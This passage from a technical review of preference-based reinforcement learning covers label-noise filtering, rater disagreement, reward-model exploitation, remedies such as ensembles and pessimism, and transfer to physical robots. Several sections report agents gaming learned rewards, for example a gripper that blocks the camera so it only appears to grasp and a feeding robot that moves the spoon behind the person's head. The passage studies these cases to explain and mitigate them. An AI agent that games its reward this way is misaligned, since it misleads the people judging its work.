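$$-\ln\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

With ρ = 0.1, this gives a loss threshold of about 2.35, so any label to which the model gives a probability below 9.5% is suspect. The program updates ρ during training. It also raises the threshold when the losses vary a lot, because the agent keeps producing new kinds of behaviour and a correct label for unfamiliar behaviour can also have a high loss. This extra tolerance shrinks over time. The program excludes labels with losses above the threshold from training, except those with the highest losses, which it reverses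 and uses.

The filter depends on a reasonably good reward model, which doesn't exist at the start. If the model rejects a correct label, it never learns from that label and may reject similar ones later. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the reward model during the exploration period to predict PEBBLE's reward for novelty. They also keep the Q-function from that period, whereas PEBBLE resets it. In tests on Walker and Quadruped with 30% of labels reversed, these changes made performance drop less when the labelled phase began and recover faster.

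It's debatable whether a novelty reward is a good starting point for judging labels. A model that has learned to value unusual postures may give a low probability to a correct label that favours ordinary walking. The early tolerance reduces this risk, and Cheng and colleagues report that RIME clearly outperformed existing methods on six locomotion and robot-arm tasks when some labels were wrong. But the labels came from a program that reversed answers at random, and such errors are the easiest for a filter to detect. If raters consistently misjudge a certain kind of clip, the model will learn their mistake and give the wrong labels a high probability.

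Yuan and colleagues tested their offline version of RIME, which filters labels, with labels from crowd workers. On six locomotion data sets, it scored 67.3 on average, compared with 60.7 for a standard network without a filter. This suggests the crowd's labels contained errors worth removing, although the filtered version also averaged three networks, which may account for some of the gain.

For every additional 10% of labels reversed, the filter's score fell by about 2.5 points, the four-expert model's by about 3.4, and that of the single network that takes earlier steps into account by about 6.8. With 30% reversed, the filter scored 59.8, the single network 57.0, and the four-expert model about 74. The filter's low scores come mainly from its reward networks, which judge each step separately. The comparison did not include a filter combined with a history-based model, which Yuan and colleagues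 leave to future work.

### When raters disagree

Filtering makes sense only if each pair has a right answer. If 60% of raters prefer a fast, wobbly walk and 40% prefer a slow, steady one, neither group is making a mistake. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this split only as a score difference of about 0.4 in favour of the fast walk, as if everyone had the same slight preference. A filter might discard the minority's labels as errors.

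Yuan and colleagues designed their four experts to handle such disagreement. They suggest that on one Hopper data set, one expert learned to focus on stability and another on forward progress. To test the idea, they trained on labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 crowd workers while keeping the total number of pairs the same. With ten workers, the four experts and the single history-based network performed about equally well. As the number of workers grew, the single network got much worse and the four experts hardly changed. This is better evidence than the overall scores, because the four experts had the same advantage in parameter count in every condition.

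Still, the design can't represent disagreement directly. The small network that weights the experts takes the clip as input but not the labeller's identity, so the model makes a single prediction for each pair, even if two workers gave opposite answers. It can apply different standards to different kinds of clips, which may help if workers disagree more about some kinds than others. To learn two people's tastes separately, a method needs data on who gave each label, which the one in *To Go Far, Go Together* uses.

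Yuan and colleagues argue that extra experts help where raters apply different standards, but their results on individual tasks only partly support this. They present the medium-sized maze as a simple case in which the single network won, but in their table the four experts scored 65.1 and the single network scored 60.4. The robot-arm tasks fit the argument better. The labels for those tasks came from only ten people, and the experts' average lead was just over one percentage point.

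### Clips that cannot be ranked

A single rater can also have two standards that conflict. A driver comparing a clip of a fast, risky drive with one of a slow, safe drive may be unable to say which is better. Both studies of the delivery game excluded every "can't tell" answer, as the 2017 method had.

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a rater prefer the first clip, prefer the second, call them equal or call them incomparable. Two clips are equal if they are equally good by every standard, and incomparable if each is better by some standard. An answer of "incomparable" therefore shows where two goals conflict.

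Each clip then needs a separate score for each goal. With two goals, speed and safety, let x be clip A's lead in speed and y its lead in safety. The model gives each possible answer a strength and, as in the Bradley-Terry model, turns the strengths' exponentials into probabilities:

| Answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| A is better | (x + y)/2 |
| B is better | −(x + y)/2 |
| Equal | a |
| Incomparable | κ\|x − y\|/√2 + b |

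The constants a and b set how readily the rater gives the last two answers, and κ sets how strongly the rater reacts to a conflict. With a = 1, b = 0 and κ = 1, the model predicts the following.

| A's lead in speed and safety | A is better | B is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and +3 | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| +3 and −3 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |

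A standard reward model that added up the two leads would treat the last two rows identically, as pairs with no difference.

The extra answer makes the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, no model that behaves sensibly in these extreme cases can have a convex loss. Roughly, "incomparable" should be the most likely answer when A is much faster and less safe, and also when A is much safer and slower. Halfway between these cases the clips are equal, and a tie should be the most likely answer. The probability of "incomparable" therefore has two peaks with a dip between them, which a convex loss doesn't allow, so training may settle on a poor solution even when the features are fixed.

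The approach also assumes that the designer knows how many goals the rater has in mind. If an agent has separate rewards for speed and safety, someone must still choose a balance between them later. A forced choice can help with that, because a rater who reluctantly picks the slow, safe clip reveals something about how much speed they would give up for safety, which an answer of "incomparable" would not.

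### The shape of the curve

All the models compared in the delivery game use the logistic function to turn a difference between clips into a probability. Knox and colleagues note that economists and psychologists commonly model choices this way. But the assumption is strong because it fixes how probabilities combine. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the function implies that they choose A over C 88% of the time. It also implies that only the difference in scores matters, so clips that score 1 and 2 are as hard to tell apart as clips that score 101 and 102.

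Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the logistic assumption has limitations, so they repeated their tests without it. They counted how often people chose the clip with the higher partial return or the lower regret, whatever the size of the difference. The interventions that had significantly improved the fit to the intended model also significantly improved this measure, so their main findings about steering don't depend on the logistic curve.

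The earlier results about what a learner can infer from the labels under partial return depend on the exact curve. But the proof that regret determines the optimal policies requires only that people choose the clip with less regret more than half the time, and choose two clips equally often when their regret is the same.

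## When does the learned reward lead the policy astray?

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to the clips that people compared. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase the predicted reward, even through behaviour that no clip has shown. If the model overrates some of that behaviour, training moves the policy towards it. The resulting behaviour, called reward exploitation, scores highly on the reward model but poorly by the true reward or by what the person wanted.

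The learned reward can lead the policy astray even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose an agent can walk in a familiar way that has a true reward of 2, which the model predicts correctly, or do any of 1,000 unfamiliar things that each have a true reward of 0. The model's prediction for each unfamiliar behaviour has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 1,000 such errors is usually about 3.2, so the behaviour with the highest predicted reward has a true reward of 0. Thorough optimisation will select that behaviour, so a better learning algorithm or longer training can make the agent behave worse.

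### When the labels stop

Christiano and colleagues found that the learned reward could lead the policy astray when they collected all their labels at the beginning of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. An error-free simulated teacher gave the labels, so wrong labels can't have been the cause. Their explanation is that the situations an agent gets into change as it learns, so a model trained only on early clips captures only part of the true reward.

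A learned reward may be unsafe to reuse even if its labels were collected throughout training. In the frozen-reward test of Ibarz and colleagues, described earlier, new agents did much worse in three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which the researchers had added because exploration in them is especially difficult. As training went on in these games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

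While a rater is still comparing clips, they will see an exploit once the agent performs it often enough, and retraining the reward model can then lower the exploit's reward. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model. During normal training, they saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong.

Human raters can also create the problem by trying to help. On Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, human labels gave clearly worse results than simulated ones, which Ibarz and colleagues attribute mainly to raters rewarding what looked like progress. The raters preferred clips where the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, and the resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. Rewarding progress had helped in Enduro. The difference may be that rewarding progress is safe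 only if the agent loses as much reward by going back as it gained by going forward, as in potential-based shaping. Otherwise, the agent can collect the reward repeatedly by going back and forth.

A reward model can predict the rater's judgments correctly and still mislead the policy when those judgments are wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More labels from the same camera view would have reinforced this behavior. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

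### Training a new policy on an old reward

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by scoring the policy that learned alongside it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same reward could train a new policy from scratch, a process called relearning.

The main experiment used the simulated Cheetah. Every run collected 2,000 labels over 50 sessions from a simulated teacher whose mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry model. The amount of practice varied between runs, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total (20,000 to 160,000 per session). For each amount, the researchers learned ten reward models, froze them, and trained five new policies on each.

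Training the original agent for longer improved its policy but made new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips in the labelled pairs explain this. With 8 million steps, the original agent soon ran well, so nearly all the clips showed good running. The reward model learned to tell good strides from slightly better ones, but got little information about how a new policy, which starts with an untrained Cheetah, should begin to improve. With 1 million steps, the clips covered good and bad behaviour more evenly.

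A second experiment shows how a single wrong prediction can make a new policy fail. The agent moved in a 20 × 20 grid with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, and it earned reward by staying in the inner room. The original agents spent most of their time there, so few labels covered the outer room. With one reward network, some new policies did substantially better than the originals, but almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero. In such cases the network can give some rarely visited part of the outer room a higher reward than anything in the inner room.

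When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new policy performed at least as well as the corresponding original policy. Averaging hardly changed the original policies' performance, so an ordinary evaluation would not have shown this benefit.

These results come from simple tasks with simulated labels. The Cheetah's true reward is close to a weighted sum of its observations and actions. McKinney and colleagues tested the ensemble only on the grid. On a smaller grid with one room, more practice did not make relearning worse. They caution that the failures in Atari may have a different cause.

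A failure to relearn matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or a different kind of agent. Someone who only needs a policy for the training environment can keep the original policy and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward only helps to train one policy shouldn't count as learning a reward function.

### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

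A reward model can also fail by relying on the wrong features, a problem called causal confusion. If good runs in the data tend to share some irrelevant property, a model that rewards this property will predict the labels well. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares this problem to a known failure in the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

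In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied the problem in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm. For each task, they generated 324 complete runs by mixing an expert's actions with different amounts of random action. A program then labeled all 52,326 possible pairs without mistakes by comparing their true rewards. They trained a reward model on these labels and a policy on the reward model, and tested the reward model on 1,770 pairs from other runs.

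| Task | Held-out labels predicted | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the failing policy earned a higher total under the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so the reinforcement learning algorithm was not at fault. In the feeding task, for example, the totals were 277 and 124.

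The feeding robot learned to move the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached from the front, where moving in one direction always brought it closer. The reward model therefore learned to reward how far the spoon moved in that direction instead of how close it was to the mouth. Suppose the true reward is minus the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimetres. Both rewards are −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, but when it is 10 cm behind, the learned reward is +10 while the true reward is still −10.

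The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds on average, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. That weight made little difference within the data, but a spinning arm moves much faster than anything in the labelled runs.

Tien and colleagues then changed the reward model's inputs. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the Reacher policy. It didn't help with the feeding task, because there the model had misused a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

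Hiding relevant inputs from the reward model was worse. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate was 4%, compared with 97% when the reward model had full information. The policy itself didn't need to observe the food, since one trained on the true reward reached 99% without doing so.

In one test, labels from a simulated teacher that made mistakes on fewer than 3% of pairs led to much worse policies than perfect labels did, although the reward model predicted held-out labels at least as well as one trained on perfect labels. Adding more labels from this teacher seemed to make the policies worse still. For itch scratching, perfect labels, more data and larger networks did not help. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just completed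 a scratch. Scratching depends on several conditions at once, including contact, movement and force, and the model had not learned to combine them.

The Cheetah was a partial exception. With 780 labels, the learned reward scored a poor policy above the expert, but with 7,140 or more it scored the expert about as high or higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. The deliberate range of the training runs, from expert to random behaviour, may also have helped. In McKinney and colleagues' experiment, the Cheetah rewards that failed on relearning were learned mostly from clips of good running. Together, the two results suggest that the range of behaviour in the labelled data matters more than the number of labels, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

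### Harder search on the same reward

A robot can also use a reward model to plan, without training a policy on it. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) used such a planner to measure how exploitation of the reward model increases as optimisation becomes more aggressive. The planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step, it simulates 256 random variations on that policy's next 20 actions and scores them with the reward model. It then averages these plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carries out the first action of the result. More aggressive optimisation puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring plans.

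The planner simulated outcomes with the environment's own physics, so errors in predicting them could not explain the failures. The table gives the true return.

| Task and source of reward | Gentler search | Harder search |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 480 | 262 |
| Cheetah, true reward | 884 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 468 | 356 |
| Hopper, true reward | 575 | 396 |
| Drawer Open, 500 simulated labels | 707 | 504 |
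| Drawer Open, 2,000 simulated labels | 899 | 948 |
| Plate Slide, 500 simulated labels | 950 | 436 |
| Plate Slide, 2,000 simulated labels | 977 | 319 |

The Cheetah shows the effect most clearly, because harder search improves performance when the planner uses the true reward but worsens it when the planner uses the learned one. On the Hopper, harder search hurts even with the true reward. The planner looks only 20 steps ahead and fails to predict some falls, so only part of the loss is due to the reward model. Using four times as many labels solved the problem for Drawer Open but not for Plate Slide.

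The human labels for Drawer Open gave the most extreme result. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which had the higher reward. When they chose a winner, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. The imitation policy alone opened the drawer in all ten of its runs. With the weakest search, the robot also opened it in all 20 runs, but with stronger search it failed in all 20.

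This experiment tests planning at run time, so the size of the effect may be different in reinforcement learning. But both methods search for behaviour with a high predicted reward, and this experiment could vary the amount of search while keeping the reward model fixed.

### Remedies and what they cost

Collecting labels throughout training is the best-supported remedy. It prevented lasting exploitation in the Atari experiments, and Bakshi and Bose found that labelling the planner's own behaviour helped more than any other remedy they tried. But a person has to be available for as long as the agent is learning. The agent also has to carry out an exploit before anyone can label it, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be dangerous on a physical robot.

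But new labels don't always help. Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original runs, and updated both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted held-out labels well, but the policy still performed poorly. This may be because they started with a reward model already trained on a large data set with misleading patterns, whereas the Atari agents received new labels from early in training.

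Averaging an ensemble can also remove some exploits. In the example with 1,000 unfamiliar behaviours, averaging five networks with independent errors would lower the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.45. The largest error would then be about 1.4, so the familiar walk, worth 2, would have the highest predicted reward. Something similar happened in the two-room experiment.

Reward networks in an ensemble share errors when they are trained on the same data. If every feeding run approaches from the front, five networks will probably all reward movement in the same direction, and averaging them won't help. Bakshi and Bose report that ensembles helped in some of their tests and hurt in others. Five networks also take about five times as much computation as one, and Ibarz and colleagues found that using an ensemble to choose queries slowed down the reward model's updates.

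Pessimism goes further than averaging by lowering the reward where predictions are uncertain. Bakshi and Bose derive how much caution a planner needs. Suppose it considers N plans and divides its weight equally among the k with the highest predicted returns. If the errors in those predictions have a standard deviation of σ across the N plans, then

$$|\text{true gain} - \text{predicted gain}| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{N}{k} - 1}$$

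A plan's gain is the amount by which its return exceeds the average plan's. Suppose the predicted returns of 256 plans follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and σ, the standard deviation of the prediction errors, is 0.3. The best plan has a predicted gain of about 2.8, but the error could be as large as 4.8, so its true return could be 2 below average. The best 64 plans have an average predicted gain of about 1.27 and a possible average error of only 0.52, so spreading the weight evenly over them guarantees an average gain of at least 0.75. If the errors vary as much as the predictions do, no choice guarantees a gain, and the planner should weight all plans equally.

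This rule requires an estimate of σ. Bakshi and Bose made theirs from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, which a program ranked by true return. On a real robot, a person would have to rank them. The rule was the safest remedy they tested, but on Drawer Open and Plate Slide it kept only 86% to 94% of the return that the imitation policy earned without search. The rule also can't detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the proposals.

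Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. The method gives a reward less weight when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when annotators give different scores. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of exploitation, but this is weak evidence for preference-based methods because the annotators were programs that gave numerical scores rather than comparisons. The method also assumes that the reward is less accurate where uncertainty is higher, which is false when all the networks make the same mistake.

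Pessimism also conflicts with exploration. UBP2, the planning method described earlier, instead adds a bonus for uncertainty. This makes sense while a person can still label the unfamiliar behaviour that results. Once the labels stop, the bonus would encourage the policy to exploit errors in the learned reward.

Another remedy is to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the labelled data, either by restricting the policy or by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Tien and colleagues tried a penalty. They trained a network to distinguish the labelled runs from those of a policy trained on the learned reward, and used its output to penalise unfamiliar states and actions. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and the policies got even worse because the agent could also exploit the fixed penalty network.

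Offline algorithms and gentle search restrict the behaviour more directly. In the planning experiments, the robot opened the drawer every time under gentle search, but failed every time under harder search with the same reward model. But a policy kept close to the data can't be much better than the data. A Hopper held strictly to its early behaviour, for example, would never learn to backflip.

The designer can also choose the reward model's inputs more carefully, as the joint speeds and the "scratched" input show. This requires knowing which features matter, but comparisons are most useful when nobody can specify the reward in that much detail.

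### Checking a reward model before use

The simplest check on a reward model is held-out accuracy, the share of labels not used in training that it predicts correctly. This check takes no extra training and reveals a model that has memorised its labels or learned nothing. But the held-out clips usually come from the same behaviour as the training clips, so they don't cover the behaviour that a new policy will produce. Tien and colleagues found that some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. A more useful test set would include clips from a policy already trained on the reward, but those clips would need new labels.

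Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares two reward functions directly. It first puts both into a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping, then rescales them to the same size. Finally, it measures how much they differ over a chosen set of transitions. If ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards, the distance is

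$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones.

The EPIC distance depends heavily on the transitions chosen to compute it. Tien and colleagues found that a large reward network was slightly closer to the true reward than a small one on the labelled runs (0.21 against 0.23). On the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced, the large network was further away (0.71 against 0.60), and no closer than an unrelated reward. The distance can also increase without the reward becoming worse for training. On a small grid used by McKinney and colleagues, it began to increase after 400,000 training steps, but new policies still learned just as well from the reward.

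Muslimani and colleagues point out a more basic limitation, which is that EPIC requires the true reward. It can help researchers study methods on benchmarks, but it can't check a reward for a task that has no known reward function. They use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient instead, a measure from 2025 that needs only a person's comparisons:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

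P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank oppositely. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number that only the person calls equal. The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If the reward function and the person rank 90 pairs the same way and 5 oppositely, and only the person calls another 5 equal, the coefficient is about 0.87.

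In January 2026, Muslimani and colleagues reported a test of whether the coefficient helps people write rewards by hand. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match an expert's preferences. All could see each clip's total reward, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). With so few people, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

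The coefficient has the same weakness as held-out accuracy as a check on a learned reward. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so the 96.6% accuracy of the Reacher model whose policy spun its arm corresponds to a coefficient of 0.93. The coefficient also ignores how much two clips differ, so it was nearly the same for the two Gran Turismo rewards described earlier.

Relearning is the only one of these checks that tests for exploits. It requires at least one full training run and may require several, because the new policies in the two-room experiment varied widely. When there is no true reward, a person has to watch the new policy and judge it.

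If the new policy fails, comparing its predicted return with that of a known good run helps locate the fault. If the reward model scores the failed policy higher, as in the feeding task, the reward is wrong. If it scores the good run higher, the learning algorithm has failed to find the behaviour that the model rewards more. This happened for the Cheetah with 52,326 labels, where the predicted return was 816 for the expert policy but only 191 for the policy trained on the learned reward.

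## Does it work on physical robots?

A policy that exploits errors in its reward model wastes computing time in simulation, but on a physical robot it can also break the robot or something nearby, and the failure takes much longer to discover. Many researchers therefore train the policy in simulation and use the physical robot only for testing.

### What changes outside simulation

The biggest difference is time. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a physical arm by reinforcement learning for 10,000 steps, which took up to 45 minutes. At that pace, a million steps, a common length for simulated robot-arm experiments, would take 75 hours. Comparing two methods on a single task, with five runs each, would take 750 hours, or about a month of continuous running.

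Walking robots have the same problem. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a simulator running 128 copies at once. Each policy needed about 4.9 million steps, which took 12 to 13 minutes on one graphics card. The policy sends 50 commands per second, so one physical robot would have to walk for 27 hours to collect the same experience, and the method trains a new policy after every ten comparisons.

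Someone also has to reset the scene. If an arm pushes a block off the table, it can't try again until a person puts the block back. If each attempt lasts 200 steps and each reset takes ten seconds, a million steps require 5,000 resets, or about 14 hours of work. A person comparing clips as fast as the raters did in 2017 could judge at least 10,000 pairs in that time. So on a physical arm, cutting the number of resets may save more human effort than cutting the number of comparisons.

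Exploration can also damage the robot, especially if the agent seeks out unusual states as PEBBLE does. Kadokawa and colleagues limited risky behaviour with explicit constraints on the robot's speed, direction and collisions, and allowed at most 10 violations of each kind in a 128-step episode. The policy learns to respect these constraints by breaking them and receiving a penalty, so the constraints would not protect a physical robot during training.

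A simulator provides the position of every object directly, but a real robot has to measure it with sensors. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, attached a printed marker to the block that their robot arm had to move and located it with external cameras. Comparisons solve part of this problem because, as Hejna and Sadigh (2022) point out in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, a person can judge behaviour without the measurements that a hand-written reward needs. But if the reward network takes the block's position as an input, the robot still has to measure that position whenever it computes a reward.

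### A few weights and a few questions

One way to save both robot time and human answers is to leave very little to learn. The designer describes each trajectory ξ by a short list of features φ(ξ), such as its length and how close it comes to obstacles. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and only the weights w are unknown:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

If the person makes no mistakes, preferring trajectory A to trajectory B means that

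$$w \cdot \left(\phi(A) - \phi(B)\right) > 0$$

Each answer therefore rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed choosing the query that removes the largest expected volume of possible weights. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) compared methods of this kind after 30 queries, using randomly generated reward functions in a driving simulator.

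The person has to wait while the computer finds the best query, so Biyik and Sadigh (2024) select several queries at once in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) starts with demonstrations and then refines the weights with comparisons. It also replaces volume removal with information gain, which considers whether the person can answer with confidence.

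*CRED* (2026) shows that this approach can work with few answers. In one of its tasks, a robot arm moves across a table. The reward has four features, shown here with their intended weights: the path's length (−1) and the number of points on the path that lie above fruit (−0.1), above accessories (−0.1) and above electronics (−2).

Suppose a direct path has length 10 and three points above a laptop, while a detour has length 13 and avoids all objects. The direct path scores −16 and the detour −13. A person who picks the detour considers three points above electronics worse than three extra units of length.

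The overall scale of the weights doesn't matter, so only three numbers are unknown. Each participant answered six queries per task, which can distinguish at most 64 sets of weights, so the answers locate the weights only roughly. The researchers measured how well the learned rewards correlated with the intended ones, then used them on physical robots and showed the results in a video. This is good evidence that people can supply a simple reward in six answers, but the video doesn't show how reliably the robots behaved.

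A similar idea works for walking styles. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), a language model turns an instruction into several candidate sets of gait parameters. The user ranks the candidates, and preference learning uses the ranking to find better parameters. Good initial candidates reduce the rounds of feedback needed.

Hejna and Sadigh object that rewards of this form are too simple for many robot tasks. They also argue that actively chosen queries are not much more efficient than random ones in practice. The first objection is strong, because someone has to know the relevant features in advance and the robot has to measure them. The second applies better to neural networks, where results are mixed, than to a reward with three unknown numbers.

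### Starting from a reward model for other tasks

Hejna and Sadigh keep the neural network and reduce the number of answers by pre-training it on other tasks. A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers has data that should help with a door. They use a method called model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for initial weights ψ that a single gradient step can adapt to any of the earlier tasks:

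$$\min_\psi \sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\right)$$

Here Dᵢ is the set of labelled comparisons for earlier task i, α is the step size, and ℒ is the usual cross-entropy loss. On a new task, the program returns to the pre-trained weights after each labelling session and adapts them to all the labels collected so far. Continuing from the previous session's weights gave worse results.

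In simulation, pre-training on ten Meta-World tasks let the method reach a success rate near 100% on almost all of six new tasks. It used a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budgets. For tasks on which PEBBLE had used 50,000 labels, the method still used 2,500, which take two to three and a half hours to provide.

Those labels came from a program. When Hejna and Sadigh tried human labels on four simulated tasks, the pairs with the most disagreement between reward networks often looked identical to people. They let people skip hard queries, added more randomly chosen ones, and trained the policy for longer between sessions. With human labels, PEBBLE completely failed to close a window but made some progress on closing a door, which the arm can do by slamming into it. The pre-trained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, which shows that knowledge from old tasks can get in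 the way of an easier solution.

Researchers tested the method on a Franka Panda arm, a common research robot. They pre-trained the reward models on labels generated by a program, trained the policies in simulation, and transferred them to the arm. On two reaching goals, the arm stopped about 6 cm from the target on average, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm for PEBBLE. On two block-pushing goals, the block ended up 5.6 and 18.8 cm from the target, compared with 17.3 and 28.0 cm for PEBBLE. Pre-training clearly helped, but a 6 cm error is still too large for the arm to grasp small objects reliably.

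### Training in simulation and transferring the policy

Prior knowledge can also come from a rough hand-written reward. Cao and colleagues add a learned correction to it:

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'\left(s, a, r_0(s,a)\right)$$

The rough reward r₀ stays fixed, while comparisons train the correction r′, which always lies between −1 and 1. In a task where the arm had to pick up a block and carry it to a target, r₀ was minus the distance between the gripper and the block. This rewards reaching the block but not lifting or carrying it, so the reward for those steps has to come from the comparisons.

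A program that knew the full reward gave 50 labels every 5,000 simulated steps. Cao and colleagues then ran the policies on a Franka Panda arm without further training. The table shows success rates (%) on the physical arm.

| Task | Simulated steps | Labels (about) | PEBBLE | Rough reward plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 500 | 33.3 | 45.0 |
| Reach | 150,000 | 1,500 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
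| Push | 600,000 | 6,000 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Push | 800,000 | 8,000 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| Pick and reach | 600,000 | 6,000 | 0.0 | 85.0 |
| Pick and reach | 800,000 | 8,000 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

Each figure summarises five training runs with 20 real episodes each. A value such as 33.3% can't be a plain average of 100 episodes, so the table probably leaves out the best and worst runs, as the interquartile means elsewhere in the paper do. The results show that a policy trained on a learned reward can transfer well, but a neural reward model still needs a lot of labelling. A person would take five to eight hours to give 6,000 answers.

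On two simulated tasks, agents trained on a rough reward alone never exceeded 60% success, while agents trained on the rough reward plus a correction learned from the comparisons reached 100%.

Cao and colleagues also collected 400 labels from five volunteers for a simulated window-opening task. Their method learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. But the interface showed each clip's total reward as a guide, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that showing such totals changes people's choices. The test therefore provides little evidence about unaided human judgement.

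Legged robots are a natural case for transfer because their gaits are hard to demonstrate. Kadokawa and colleagues tested whether people can tell the clips apart. Five people compared 105 pairs of videos of the ANYmal robot with a reference video, judging only body height and tilt. They answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time for the most similar pairs, but everyone could choose when the difference was large enough. Answers took about seven seconds on average.

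A policy that continues training from its previous version tends to keep moving in a similar way, so people can't tell many of the pairs apart. *DAPPER* therefore trains each new policy from scratch and compares it with earlier ones. It also trains a second network to predict whether a person could tell two policies apart, and rewards the new policy for being distinguishable. With a simulated annotator, the method needed hundreds of queries, about a tenth as many as earlier approaches. It also did better with labels from GPT-5, because the clearer pairs raised their accuracy from about 62% to 85%.

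Kadokawa and colleagues varied the simulation's sensor noise and physical properties during training to prepare the policies for the physical robot, ANYmal. The robot then walked with a low crawling gait learned in simulation. The paper shows this in pictures and a video but gives no success rate. The reward model used up to six hand-designed features, such as body height and the timing of the feet, which had to be measured only in simulation.

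Transferring a policy from simulation avoids nearly all the difficulties of physical training, but annotators can only correct behavior that appears in the simulated clips. If the simulated floor grips better than the real one, the clips won't show the robot slipping, so annotators can't teach it to avoid gaits that slip on the real floor.

### General-purpose reward models

A reward model that already covers many tasks could make training on the robot itself practical. Liang and colleagues built one, Robometer, from Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model, using more than a million recordings of people, simulated robots and physical robots. Robometer takes a video and a written instruction. For each frame, it estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and whether the task is complete.

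Successful recordings provide labels for progress almost for free, since the frame halfway through counts as 0.5. Failed recordings don't, because a robot may approach a cup, lift it and then drop it. To make use of failures as well, a program generates comparisons of three kinds:

- a successful attempt is better than a failed attempt at the same task;
- a video of the task in the instruction is better than a video of a different task;
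- a video of steady progress is better than a version in which part of it runs backwards.

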